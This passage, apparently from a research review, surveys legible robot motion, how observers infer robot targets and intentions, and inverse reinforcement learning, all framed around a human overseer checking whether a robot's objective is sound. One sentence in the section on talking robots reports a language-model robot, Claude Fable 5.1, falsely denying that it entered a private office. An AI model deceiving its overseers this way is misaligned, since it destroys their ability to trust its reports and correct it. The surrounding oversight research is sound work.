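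Even an observer who shares the expected cost may not be paying attention. Goyal and colleagues divide the cost by a number, λ, that is larger for more distracted observers. In the worked example, λ is 1. Raising it to 2 would lower the right-hand target's probability at the halfway point from 0.61 to 0.55 for the straight path and from 0.76 to 0.64 for the bend. With a very large λ, the observer would learn almost nothing from any movement.

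The assumption that the observer has a full view fails from some positions. A swing to the right is obvious to someone sitting opposite the robot, but someone watching from the side may hardly notice it. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) project the path and the targets onto a flat image of what the observer sees and calculate the cost in that image. From the side, the farther bottle appears higher in the image, so an arm reaching for it exaggerates its motion upwards. This path is clearer from the side but less clear to someone with a full view.

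They also allow for objects that block the view. While the hand is out of sight, nothing it does can affect the observer's belief, so exaggerating its motion there doesn't help. Their software sends the hand straight through the hidden part of its path and saves the extra length for the parts the observer can see. When the hand reappears, the modeled observer considers only its current position, regardless of how it moved behind the obstacle.

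An observer may miss the start of a robot's path across a room. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, planned paths for a robot waiter approaching one of two restaurant tables. They replaced the weight T − t with one that depends on where the robot appears in a seated customer's field of view. The weight is 1 in the centre and falls steadily to 0 at 60 degrees to either side. They also replaced the robot's actual path so far with the shortest route to its present position, because the customer may not have seen how it got there. This doesn't affect the probabilities, since the term for the path so far cancels anyway. The robot's route changes because the new weight favours clear movements where the customer can see them. A path planned for one customer may be less clear to another at the same table, so the designers of a robot with several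 overseers would have to decide whose view matters most.

### Learning legible motion from examples

The calculation also becomes difficult for real robots. The planner needs V_G, the lowest cost of reaching a target, for every target from every point along the path. Dragan and Srinivasa have a simple formula for it in their example, but not for an arm with many joints that has to avoid obstacles. Their method improves the path through small adjustments, so it can get stuck on one that is better than similar paths but not the best overall.

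Several recent methods avoid this by learning from examples with diffusion models. These are neural networks that learn to remove random noise from examples and can then turn noise into a new movement step by step. In *Legibility Diffuser*, Bronars, Cheng and Xu (2024) trained one on human demonstrations that included several ways of reaching each target. At each step, the network predicts a reach for the true target and a reach for the other target, and the software pushes the movement towards the first and away from the second. The push is strongest at the start, much like the weight T − t. The researchers found that letting the push fade was critical for making the robot both legible and reliable at reaching its target.

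*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting that controls how legibly a robot moves, from −1 to 1. At 1 the robot moves as legibly as it can, at 0 it takes the most predictable path, and at −1 it moves as ambiguously as possible. One diffusion model draws a rough path with the chosen degree of legibility, and a second turns it into robot actions. In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, the top setting did about as well as Legibility Diffuser, and movements became steadily clearer as the setting increased.

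In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) programmed a robot to exaggerate its motion only when another target lies inside an ellipse drawn around its route to the true one. Otherwise, the robot takes an efficient path. They left the original diffusion model unchanged and trained small additional networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and one on the most efficient fifth.

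They compared their generator with an ordinary diffusion model and their own reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser. The table gives average scores for block reaching in simulation, scaled so that 0 is the lowest value in the training data and 1 is the highest. Separation measures how far the hand stays from the wrong block, with early moments counting for more. Efficiency is higher for shorter paths.

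| Generator | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Exaggerates only when needed | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Legibility Diffuser's paths stay furthest from the wrong block, but this requires long detours, even when the target is already obvious. The new generator's paths pass somewhat closer to the wrong block in ambiguous scenes and are the shortest in clear ones.

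Separation is a questionable measure of legibility because, like the score without a trust region, it would be very high for a hand that wandered off across the room. The main restraint on these generators is their training data, since they are unlikely to exaggerate more than the demonstrations did. The demonstrations therefore act as a rough trust region, but nobody has set its limit by checking when observers become confused. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues ran their generator on a real arm as well as in simulation but left tests with human observers to future work, as did Shi and colleagues.

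## How often do observers name the right target?

Most tests of legible motion show people part of a robot's reach and ask which of two nearby objects it is heading for. Guessing would be right half the time, so the important result is how early people start to do better than that. The results are hard to compare because some researchers report the share of right answers and others report answering times, scores that combine speed with accuracy, or distances on a table.

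### A reach for one of two objects

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a simulated dot, the robot HERB, and a human with the head cropped out to hide the eyes. Each character reached for the right-hand object of two, either along the path that scored as more predictable in the researchers' model or along one that swung out to the right. Six of the nine groups of participants watched one video each and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the target.

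Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. Legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73, while someone guessing at random moments would average 2.5, so people learned a good deal even from predictable motion. Legible motion helped, but the type of motion accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. These averages can't be converted into a percentage of right answers, because quick answers with some mistakes can score the same as slower answers that are all correct.

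The type of character did not reliably affect scores overall. The swing seemed to help less with the human, though, as people named the human's target accurately but later. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people quickly lose confidence when a human moves even slightly oddly. For HERB, their legibility formula had predicted only a small gain, from 0.63 to 0.67.

The other three groups knew the target, imagined how the character would reach for it, and then rated how well each video matched what they had imagined. The predictable path was the better match for the dot and the human, but HERB's swing matched people's expectations at least as well as its predictable path did. To find out why, the researchers held the interviews in which five people each imagined a different movement. One thought HERB would move one joint at a time, so that its hand would travel in two straight lines, and another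 thought it would push against the other object to get a grip on the bottle.

The model was built on the assumption that all observers would expect the same efficient path. This also matters for naming targets, because the path it scores as clearest may not be the clearest to an observer who expects a different one.

Dragan and Srinivasa then recruited another 320 people, 297 of whom gave usable answers, to find out when further exaggeration stops helping. They made seven versions of the dot's movement, from the most predictable path to the most exaggerated, which had a cost limit of 320. Average scores rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. This time the amount of exaggeration accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores.

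The researchers had expected the widest swings to lower scores, but scores didn't fall significantly even at 320. The scoring method had hidden a problem, because people who saw the widest swing tended to answer either almost at once or at the end, so their scores showed little about how they interpreted the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people had to answer after watching the first half of a movement. They were more accurate and more confident at a limit of 40 than on the most predictable path or at 320. People who saw the widest swing were also more likely than those who saw the moderate one to think the dot was heading for neither object.

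### Naming the target in time to use it

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested whether identifying a robot's target sooner helps people do a task with it. Eighteen people prepared tea orders beside a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant gathered the ingredients for that colour. In the order that mattered most for the test, the robot reached for one of two cups that stood close together.

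Participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups stood far apart, participants did equally well with both kinds of motion. But identifying the cup sooner did not reliably shorten the whole task. Some participants hesitated after working out the right cup and looked back at the robot to make sure. An overseer who has to decide whether to stop a robot might lose time in the same way.

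The researchers also tested motion from a planner that only avoids collisions and reaches the goal. Its paths were erratic, and participants took much longer to identify the cup. The comparison is somewhat unfair to such planners, because the researchers generated several paths and chose the one with the lowest legibility score. One participant still identified the cups very quickly. He had noticed that the robot fetched them in the same order each time, so he hardly needed to watch its arm.

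The clearest percentages come from *Legible Shared Autonomy*, in which 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two goals close together. Software inferred which goal the person wanted and helped to steer. Halfway through each attempt, the researchers paused the dot and asked which goal the software had inferred. When the software helped along the most efficient path, participants were right in 54% of 100 attempts, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. When it steered legibly, to make its inferred goal easier to recognise, they were right in 96% of attempts at a medium level of legibility and 99% at a high level.

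These figures probably overstate how well an overseer would do. Participants knew which goal they wanted, so anyone who thought the software had identified it could name that goal. The share of attempts in which they said it had done so was also 96% at the medium setting and 99% at the high one. The researchers did not directly test cases in which the software had high confidence in the wrong goal, which are the mistakes an overseer mainly needs to spot. They warn that strong help towards the wrong goal could be harder for a person to ignore.

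Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (*Legibot*, 2024) showed 132 participants videos of a simulated restaurant robot approaching one of two people, seen from the position of one of the two. Participants saw the first three quarters of the robot's route in three parts. After each part, they said whether the robot was coming to them or going to the other person, or that they were not sure.

The researchers averaged the share of right answers over the three parts of the approach, giving the first part a little over half the weight. The 95% or similar range for this average was 0.75 to 0.85 for legible motion and 0.5 to 0.6 for an ordinary planner. Picking one of the two people at random would score 0.5. Legible motion had a clear advantage in the first two parts but no reliable one in the third, so its benefit was that observers could name the right person earlier.

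### Crowded tables, viewing angles and distraction

A real table may hold many more than two objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch from the same room as two-armed Baxter robots reached for objects. One table held five objects in a row, where a random guess would be right 20% of the time, and another held 20 in a jumble, where it would be right 5% of the time. The robot paused partway through each reach, and participants ranked up to five guesses.

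Observers' guesses were further from the true object when the table held 20 objects than when it held five, whichever of two legible planners the robot used. One planner was an established design, and the other was a new one that steered the hand away from every object except the target. The two planners did about equally well with five objects, but the new one did better with 20. A test with few objects may therefore fail to show which planner would serve an overseer better on a crowded table.

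Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues reported distances instead of percentages, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. A guess at the object next to the target counts as a near miss, but the difference may matter if one is a spoon and the other a knife. The number of objects and their crowding also changed together, so the results don't show which worsened the guesses more. Many participants found sharp turns and sudden stops confusing and asked for smoother or straighter movements. The stops were partly due to the experiment, since the robot had to pause for their guesses.

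In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) tested how well formulas for legibility agree with people. They designed eight movements by hand for a robot arm with three objects in front of it, and recruited 640 people, about 80 for each movement. Each participant saw the first quarter of one movement, then the first half, the first three quarters and then all of it, and guessed the target each time. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

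Accuracy generally rose as people saw more of a movement, but for one movement it dipped at the halfway point. Two movements, only one of which the researchers had meant to be confusing, led people to the wrong object at first. Watching for longer therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer until the hand is close to its target.

The researchers also tested whether viewing angle affects accuracy. They showed another 102 people the first half of two simulated reaches, with four objects on the table, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each participant watched from one of three angles, and the share who named the right object varied with the angle even though the robot's movement was the same. Two movements are too few to show which angle is best in general, but a single accuracy figure for a robot may be misleading if its overseer watches from a different angle.

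Wallkotter and colleagues compared people's answers with ten formulas from six papers. With three objects, most formulas matched the answers only moderately, with correlations of about 0.5 in absolute value. The formula based on Dragan and Srinivasa's model rated the straight one of the two simulated reaches as clearer, but people found it less clear. The researchers used settings from the original papers, and adjusting them might have improved the match. Still, a high score from a formula doesn't reliably show that people will find a motion clear, so researchers need to ask them.

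Distraction is harder to assess, because participants in the main experiment on it never had to name a target. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. For each encounter, they measured how many seconds before the closest point the person and the robot were on course to pass comfortably, at least 0.8 metres apart. The time was 1.63 seconds with the controller that best signalled a passing side, 0.28 seconds with one that only avoided collisions, and 0.08 seconds with one that made the robot's destination clear.

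Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The best side-signalling controller again did better than the one that only avoided collisions, with 2.35 seconds compared with 0.81. The researchers found no evidence that distraction changed the benefit of legible motion. Distracted people also walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres a second instead of 1.11, so the longer times don't mean that they read the robot better.

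Goyal and colleagues treat these times as a sign of how early people worked out where the robot would pass. But a robot that signals a side also moves out of the way, and this robot did a larger share of the avoiding when it signalled, so a person could have ended up on a comfortable course without inferring anything. The hallway results are good evidence that legible motion helps distracted people get past a robot, but they don't show how much distraction reduces an overseer's accuracy.

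### Getting used to a robot

An overseer who works with the same robot every day might learn how it moves. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with HERB in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014). They showed 25 people the start of a reach and its target, then three videos of different ways the arm might get there, and asked which matched the movement they had expected. Participants picked HERB's actual movement 62% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The figure rose to 77% after they watched HERB reach for a bottle in 13 situations.

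Accuracy reached 84% in situations that participants had already seen, but it did not improve when the bottle stood in new positions at the limits of the task. The researchers then changed HERB's planner so that the arm moved more from the shoulder and less from the wrist, the opposite of how people reach. With 24 new participants, accuracy rose from 34% to only 48%. When one of the other videos showed the more natural movement, slightly more people chose it than chose the kind of movement they had just been watching.

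Groups who saw 21 or 29 examples of the less natural movement did no better afterwards than the group who saw 13. The group who saw 29 did somewhat worse, though that may have been chance. Dragan and Srinivasa also made learning easier than it would be at work by using a single task and telling people to study how the robot moved.

The experiment concerns predicting a movement when the target is known, whereas an overseer usually has to infer the target from the movement. Better expectations of how a robot moves should also help her name an unknown target, since she would know what a reach for each object looks like. The experiment didn't test that, and it gives reason to doubt that she could learn the movement patterns of a robot that moves very differently from a person.

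### Will the car stop?

Pedestrians face a similar problem when they judge whether an approaching car will yield. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) covers experiments in which people met self-driving cars in simulated streets. In 71% of the scenarios, the car might yield or drive on. Seven of the studies compared ways of driving, and their results suggest that slowing down early helps pedestrians understand that a car is yielding and makes them more comfortable.

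People recognize that a car is slowing down more reliably than that it is speeding up. In *Effect of vehicle external acceleration signal light on pedestrian-vehicle interaction*, participants correctly identified slowing down 94% of the time, constant speed 76% of the time, and speeding up only 67% of the time. Guessing at random among the three would be right 33% of the time. Failing to notice that a car is speeding up is the most dangerous of these errors for a pedestrian. When a light on the outside of the car signaled acceleration, participants were right at least 97% of the time in all three cases.

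Noticing that a car is slowing down is also different from knowing that it will yield, but in many experiments the cars slow down only when they are going to yield. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), for instance, a car that was not going to yield kept to 50 km/h, while one that was going to yield braked over 35 metres and stopped four metres from the pedestrian. Participants who noticed the braking could infer that the car would yield.

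*Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* describes a street where two cars are waiting at a red light 34 metres beyond the pedestrian and two more are approaching. The approaching cars have to slow down for the light anyway, so their braking doesn't show whether they will yield to the pedestrian. An overseer can face the same ambiguity when a robot arm slows down near a glass, which it might do either to pick up the glass or to pass it safely.

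### Correct answers and good impressions

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a robot, how comfortable they feel or how clear its movements seem, but the answers can miss real differences. In the tea experiment, participants named the cup sooner when the motion was legible rather than predictable, and 12 of the 18 preferred legible motion overall. But their ratings of trust, safety and clarity didn't differ reliably between the two. In the hallway experiment, people rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading. These ratings didn't differ reliably between controllers that had very different effects on how people walked.

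People's accounts of what they saw can also be wrong. Dragan and colleagues' participants tended to rate legible motion as closer to what they would have expected, though the researchers had thought predictable motion would seem more natural. Some participants wrongly said that the predictable reach had headed for the other cup at first. When 16 other people watched videos without having to work out the target, about 70% chose the predictable reach as the one they had expected. The researchers concluded that people who find a movement useful come to see it as natural. An overseer's report that a robot "moves the way it should" may therefore mean only that the overseer finds the robot easy to work with.

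Ratings can also improve without evidence that people name the target more accurately. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, 15 people controlled a real robot arm, and their average rating of how intuitive it was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10 when the arm moved legibly. The researchers didn't ask these participants which object the robot had inferred, because stopping the arm partway would have disrupted the task and raised safety risks. Legible reaches also took about 12% longer.

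People who feel safe near a robot can stand too close to it. In the familiarity research, 16 people stood as close to HERB as they could while still feeling sure its arm wouldn't hit them. They stood 33 inches away on average before they had seen it move, and about seven inches closer after watching examples of its reaches. The average position was then close to the true safe distance, but half of the participants were too close. Their comfort ratings on a questionnaire hardly changed.

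### Goals that are not on the list

In every experiment in which people named a target, the robot was heading for one of the objects or people in view. Some researchers let participants answer "not sure", which is different from answering that the robot was doing something else. Participants could therefore do well by ruling out less likely targets.

The follow-up to the exaggeration experiment came closest to testing whether people notice when a dot is heading for neither of two objects. It asked people how strongly they believed this, but the dot was always heading for one of the objects, so the follow-up could measure false alarms but not correct detections.

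The experiments also made it unrealistically easy to watch for wrong targets. Participants knew they had to name the target, watched for minutes rather than whole shifts, and chose between two plausible objects. An overseer may see a robot reach for the right object hundreds of times before it reaches for the wrong one.

A more realistic test would have a robot clear bottles from a table for an hour and, a few times, reach for a cloth behind them. Observers would have no list of possible targets and could stop the arm whenever something seemed wrong. The researchers would count the wrong reaches that people stopped in time and the right ones they stopped needlessly. Exaggerated motion might help people catch wrong reaches but also cause needless stops, if a wide swing towards the correct bottle makes them think the robot is reaching for something else.

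## When do people see intentions that a robot does not have?

Intent attribution means ascribing goals, beliefs or intentions to a robot. An observer can get the robot's real target wrong, for example by naming the wrong bottle, or can ascribe an intention to a robot that has none. Suppose a robot arm knocks over a glass because its camera is badly calibrated. A supervisor who thinks the arm was hurrying has invented a motive, and she may adjust the speed setting instead of the camera.

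### The intentional stance

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) describes three strategies that the philosopher Daniel Dennett says people use to predict what something will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of nature, as when a chemist predicts how molecules will behave. The design stance relies on what a thing is built to do, as when a driver expects the brake pedal to slow the car without knowing how the brakes work. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

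People can take this stance without believing that robots have minds. Someone who says that a robot vacuum cleaner "wants" to return to its charger may just find the description handy. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that few experiments ask people whether they believe a robot's mind really exists. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, argue that the difference between the design and intentional stances helps explain why people regard social robots as mere artefacts but interact with them as if they were real agents.

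An overseer needs to know whether something in a robot functions as the belief or desire she ascribes to it, but she doesn't have to settle whether the robot has a mind. "It thinks the cup is empty" is true in this limited sense if the robot's software estimates that the cup is empty and the arm moves accordingly.

### How researchers measure it

Marchesi and colleagues made a questionnaire from 34 picture stories about iCub, a childlike humanoid robot. Each story had three photographs and two explanations of what the robot was doing. One explanation referred to the robot's design, such as a calibration or a malfunction, and the other to a mental state, such as curiosity or a desire. People moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, from 0 for completely mechanical to 100 for completely mental.

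The 106 people scored 40.73 on average, so they leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. The averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78, even though the robot and its facial expression were the same in every story. Of the 89 people who had no experience with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. Individual answers tended towards the ends of the scale, which suggests that people usually chose one kind of explanation rather than giving weight to both.

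The scores measure which explanation people prefer, not whether that explanation is correct. Marchesi and colleagues wrote the explanations to be equally plausible, and they edited some of the photographs. The questionnaire also has no human comparison, because people found it very strange to explain a person's behaviour in terms of calibration.

*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) compared how people explain the behaviour of a person and a humanoid robot, using pictures and descriptions of each doing the same things. People explained both in similar terms, including mental causes, but were less confident in their judgements about the robot. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* cautions that surveys like this capture what people think when they consider a scene, which may differ from how they react to a robot in front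 of them.

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) is the largest survey of this research, covering 155 studies. It finds that people attribute mental states to robots more readily than to computers but less readily than to other people. It also finds that what people report can conflict with their behaviour or brain activity. Someone may deny that a robot wants anything and still react to it as though it does. So an overseer's account of how she thinks about a robot doesn't reliably predict how she will treat it.

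### Appearance, timing and response

The review finds that attribution depends on the robot's appearance, behaviour and identity, and on the observer's age and motivation. Socially interactive behaviour also seems to affect how far people distinguish between computers, robots and humans. How much people follow an agent's gaze in turn depends on whether they see it as having a mind, as Abubshait and Wiese (2017) note in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*. An overseer who sees a humanoid's head turn may therefore look where it seems to be looking, even if its main camera is on its wrist.

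People can see intentions in a robot that has no face. In *ELEGNT* (2025), a study of a robot without a human form, some participants saw attention and intention even in movements designed only to complete a task.

Timing can have the same effect, as *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026) found with robotic benches outside a library. Eleven participants connected a bench's movement with their own presence, and one said the benches moved "because we came in". The intention they saw also depended on which way they were walking. Four people who were facing a bench said it was coming towards them, while two who were walking in the same direction as a bench said it was following them. Another, on the way to the entrance, thought it was moving aside to let people in.

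*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that a robot's behaviour and how researchers described it affected how much of a mind people saw in the robot in virtual settings, but not in the real world. Online experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how an overseer will think about a robot in the same room.

### What has the robot seen?

Even an overseer who is right about a robot's goal can misjudge what the robot knows. Thellman and Ziemke argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that to explain a robot's behaviour, people must reliably judge what it knows or believes from its senses, and that most people who deal with robots don't understand those senses well. A robot may have a laser scanner that works in the dark or a camera that cannot detect glass, and people may not be able to tell this from its appearance.

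*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) tested this with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. An experimenter put a ball in one of two baskets, drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other basket. Somebody then asked the robot where the ball was, and it answered by pointing. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before either arm moved, which showed where they expected the robot to point.

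In a simpler practice trial, 20 of the 22 people who looked at an arm before the robot pointed expected it to point to the ball. When an opaque curtain hid the ball's move to a new basket, 11 of 13 expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a person would. When the curtain was transparent, 4 of 10 expected it to point to the old basket and 6 to the new one. People apparently assumed that an opaque curtain would block the robot's view but were unsure whether it could see through a clear one, although ten predictions are too few to conclude much.

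The Pepper in the videos could not see. The researchers had arranged its answers, so participants were wrong whenever they attributed a belief about the ball to it. Participants could still predict where it would point in the practice trial because the researchers had made it behave as if it could see.

The researchers then showed participants a robot that contradicted the usual assumptions by answering correctly from behind the opaque curtain or wrongly from behind the transparent one. Participants' predictions were right 26% of the time in the first trial, 64% in the second, and between 69% and 75% in the next three. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can gradually learn what a robot perceives. But the ball changed baskets in every trial, so the correct arm alternated, and participants could have done as well by noticing this pattern without learning anything about the robot's vision.

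Telling people what the robot could perceive had less effect than one might expect. In another experiment, people who had read a description of the robot's abilities predicted correctly 63% of the time, compared with 44% for people who had not. This difference was not statistically reliable, but with only 74 predictions, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The description did reliably help in the trials where the robot could supposedly see through the opaque curtain.

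The hard cases for an overseer are those in which a robot's perception error looks like a bad objective. Suppose a robot arm doesn't slow down when someone's hand comes near it. It may have detected the hand and given it too little weight, or it may have failed to detect it. How strongly the overseer should suspect the objective depends on how often the camera misses hands. Suppose, for illustration, that she thinks there is a 5% chance that the robot's objective ignores hands, in which case it never slows down for them. If the objective is sound, the robot slows down whenever it detects a hand. If she believes the camera misses 1% of hands, a single failure to slow down should make her 84% sure that the objective is at fault. If the camera actually misses 20%, she should be only 21% sure.

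### Cheats, plots and mistakes

People's readiness to see intentions matters most when a robot does something wrong. The best-known experiments have robots cheat at games. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2010 experiment by Short and colleagues in which people played rock-paper-scissors against a robot. In some games the robot played fairly, in others it announced that it had won when it had lost, and in others it changed its hand to a winning gesture after the throw. People spoke more to the cheating robots, which the researchers took as a sign that people saw them as agents. People also attributed more agency to the robot that changed its hand than to the one that only made a false announcement. A false announcement is perhaps easier to explain as a fault, since a robot might misread the other player's hand.

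In a later experiment by Litoiu and colleagues, which Yasuda and colleagues also describe, the robot sometimes changed its hand to win and sometimes to lose or tie. People were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win. The robot moved in much the same way each time, so participants must have relied on the outcome to decide whether the movement was intentional. An overseer who reasons this way may be suspicious of faults that happen to benefit a robot and too forgiving of those that don't.

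People rated a robot as fairly intentional even when it played a game honestly, so cheating added little to the rating. *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) analysed ratings from 179 people who watched videos of either a human or a robot playing the board game Battleship. In one of the videos, the player cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robot's average rating for intentionality was 4.91 when it played honestly and 5.29 when it cheated. The human's rose from 5.02 to 5.81.

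In *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025), two robots shaped like desk lamps joined a card game in which people bet chocolate coins. One robot was the dealer and the other gave tips by pressing buttons. For 24 of the 48 participants, the first nine tips were right and the tenth was wrong, and they lost all their winnings. In interviews afterwards, 18 of the 24 brought up the robots' intentions. Sixteen of these thought the adviser had worked with the dealer to deceive them ("it was their plan all along"), and only two thought it had made a mistake.

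This result does not show how people would interpret a wrong tip on its own, because after the final round the two lamps turned towards each other and made a celebratory movement, which gave participants good reason to suspect a plot. A researcher was also operating the robots from outside the room, so participants were right that somebody had planned their loss, but wrong to think it was the lamps. Similarly, the experimenters in the rock-paper-scissors games had decided in advance that the robot would cheat. Robots with real faults would provide better evidence about how people interpret errors.

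Plotting also requires more of a robot than pursuing a simple goal. To deceive a player deliberately, the lamp would need some representation of what the player believed. *The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023) argues that robots act mainly on beliefs and desires about their surroundings and have no working model of other minds. If so, people who suspect an elaborate scheme may be crediting the robot with an ability it lacks. This reason for doubt is weaker for robots run by general language models, which can describe what other people believe.

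People may see intentions in a robot's real faults because the faults are unexpected. In *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?* (2011), Terada and Ito had people play a children's game with a robot that acted against the players' predictions, and concluded that unexpected behaviour is a cue for attributing intentions. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports that people reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions.

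People also miss intentions that a robot does have. Some participants in *ELEGNT* disliked it when the robot moved for no apparent reason, and one thought such movements might imply a lack of attention, although the designers had meant them to be expressive. People have also excused a robot's deceptive reach as an error. Missing an intention is more dangerous for an overseer than seeing one that isn't there, because she may let a robot with a bad objective keep working.

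### When a robot talks

Speech gives people more than movement to interpret, but it doesn't always make them see more of a mind in the robot. Yasuda and colleagues tested this in their own rock-paper-scissors experiment with 80 people. Each person saw the robot respond to two of its losses in one of four ways: it changed its hand to win, cursed, insulted the player or, as a control, said that it needed to stretch its hand. People reacted emotionally to the cheating, the cursing and the insults, but only those whose robot cheated were reliably more likely than the control group to describe it as an agent afterwards. On average, people whose robot cheated spoke about 35% of their words in the rounds when it did so. The corresponding figures for the other groups were 15% for insults, 10% for cursing and 7% for hand-stretching.

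With 20 people in each group, the written descriptions did not differ reliably between cheating and the other two offences, so the experiment doesn't prove that actions count for more than words. The robot's lines were also scripted. A robot that speaks through a language model can answer questions about what it has seen and why it moved, so it could correct an overseer who wrongly assumes it noticed a hand. It could also give her a false but convincing explanation, as when Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office.

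To test whether conversation changes how people interpret a robot's movement, researchers could show people the same reach with no explanation, a true explanation and a false one, and measure how often they identify the real cause. Researchers could not rely on ratings of how intelligent or humanlike the robot seems, because a fluent explanation might raise those ratings whether or not it was true.

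### Is the intentional stance useful to an overseer?

The intentional stance is useful because it often lets people predict what a robot will do without knowing anything about its software. Nearly everyone who made a prediction in Pepper's practice trial was right, although the robot could neither see the ball nor want to point at it. An overseer watching an arm reach for a bottle needs the same kind of prediction and has no time to think about motor commands. Her prediction is the same whether or not she believes that the robot really wants the bottle.

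The case against inferring a robot's intentions from its motion is strongest when something has gone wrong and the overseer has to explain why. The participants who lost their chocolate coins could describe what the lamps had done, but most of those who discussed intentions explained the lamps' behavior incorrectly. Participants who received the wrong tip also had more negative attitudes to robots in general afterwards than those who received only right ones, at least for a while. An overseer who mistakes a calibration fault for malice might likewise stop other robots that are working properly.

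The curtain experiment suggests why the stance can work well for prediction but badly for explanation. In Dennett's method, the observer works out what an agent ought to believe, given its situation. She can usually do this for another person by imagining what she would see from the same place, but for a robot she needs to know what its sensors detected and how its software interpreted the data. She can seldom learn either from watching it move.

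## How much can behaviour reveal about an objective in principle?

Real observers miss things and misjudge what a robot's sensors detect. Suppose an observer had neither limit, understood how the robot's surroundings work, and knew from unlimited observation exactly how often it takes each action in each situation. She would therefore know the robot's policy, but she would still have to infer the objective behind it. Researchers have proved how much she could infer, which depends on what she assumes about the robot.

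### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give programs reward functions that lead to successful behaviour. An overseer would instead use IRL to check that a robot has the right objective.

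The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (situations the robot can be in), the actions available, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives immediately. A policy is optimal if the robot could never gain by departing from it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem, which turns this condition into a list of inequalities:

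(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_a and P_π give the probabilities of moving between states under action a and under the robot's policy, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from each state onwards. The inequality therefore means that departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it would not increase this expected reward.

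The inequalities rule out some reward functions, and all the rest fit the behaviour equally well. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule produces a single answer but doesn't guarantee that it is the true one.

The original version also assumes perfect behaviour, so one slip by the robot can rule out its real objective. The maximum-entropy version allows for imperfect behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the probability of action a in state s as

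π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing with the policy, including a small bonus for varied behaviour. Apart from this bonus, the formula is the step-by-step rule from Baker and colleagues' maze model, with 1/λ in place of β, so a larger λ means a more random robot.

Mistakes are informative in this version. If λ is 1 and a robot takes one of two routes 88% of the time, the value of that route must be 2 units higher. A robot that made no mistakes would always take the better route, so an observer couldn't tell how much better it was.

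### Potential shaping

Even this extra information is consistent with many objectives. Suppose a robot has to carry a tray to a dining table and can go through the hall or the kitchen. Either route takes two steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table below gives two possible objectives.

| | Objective A | Objective B |
|---|---|---|
| Start to hall | −1 | −5 |
| Hall to table | 10 | 10 |
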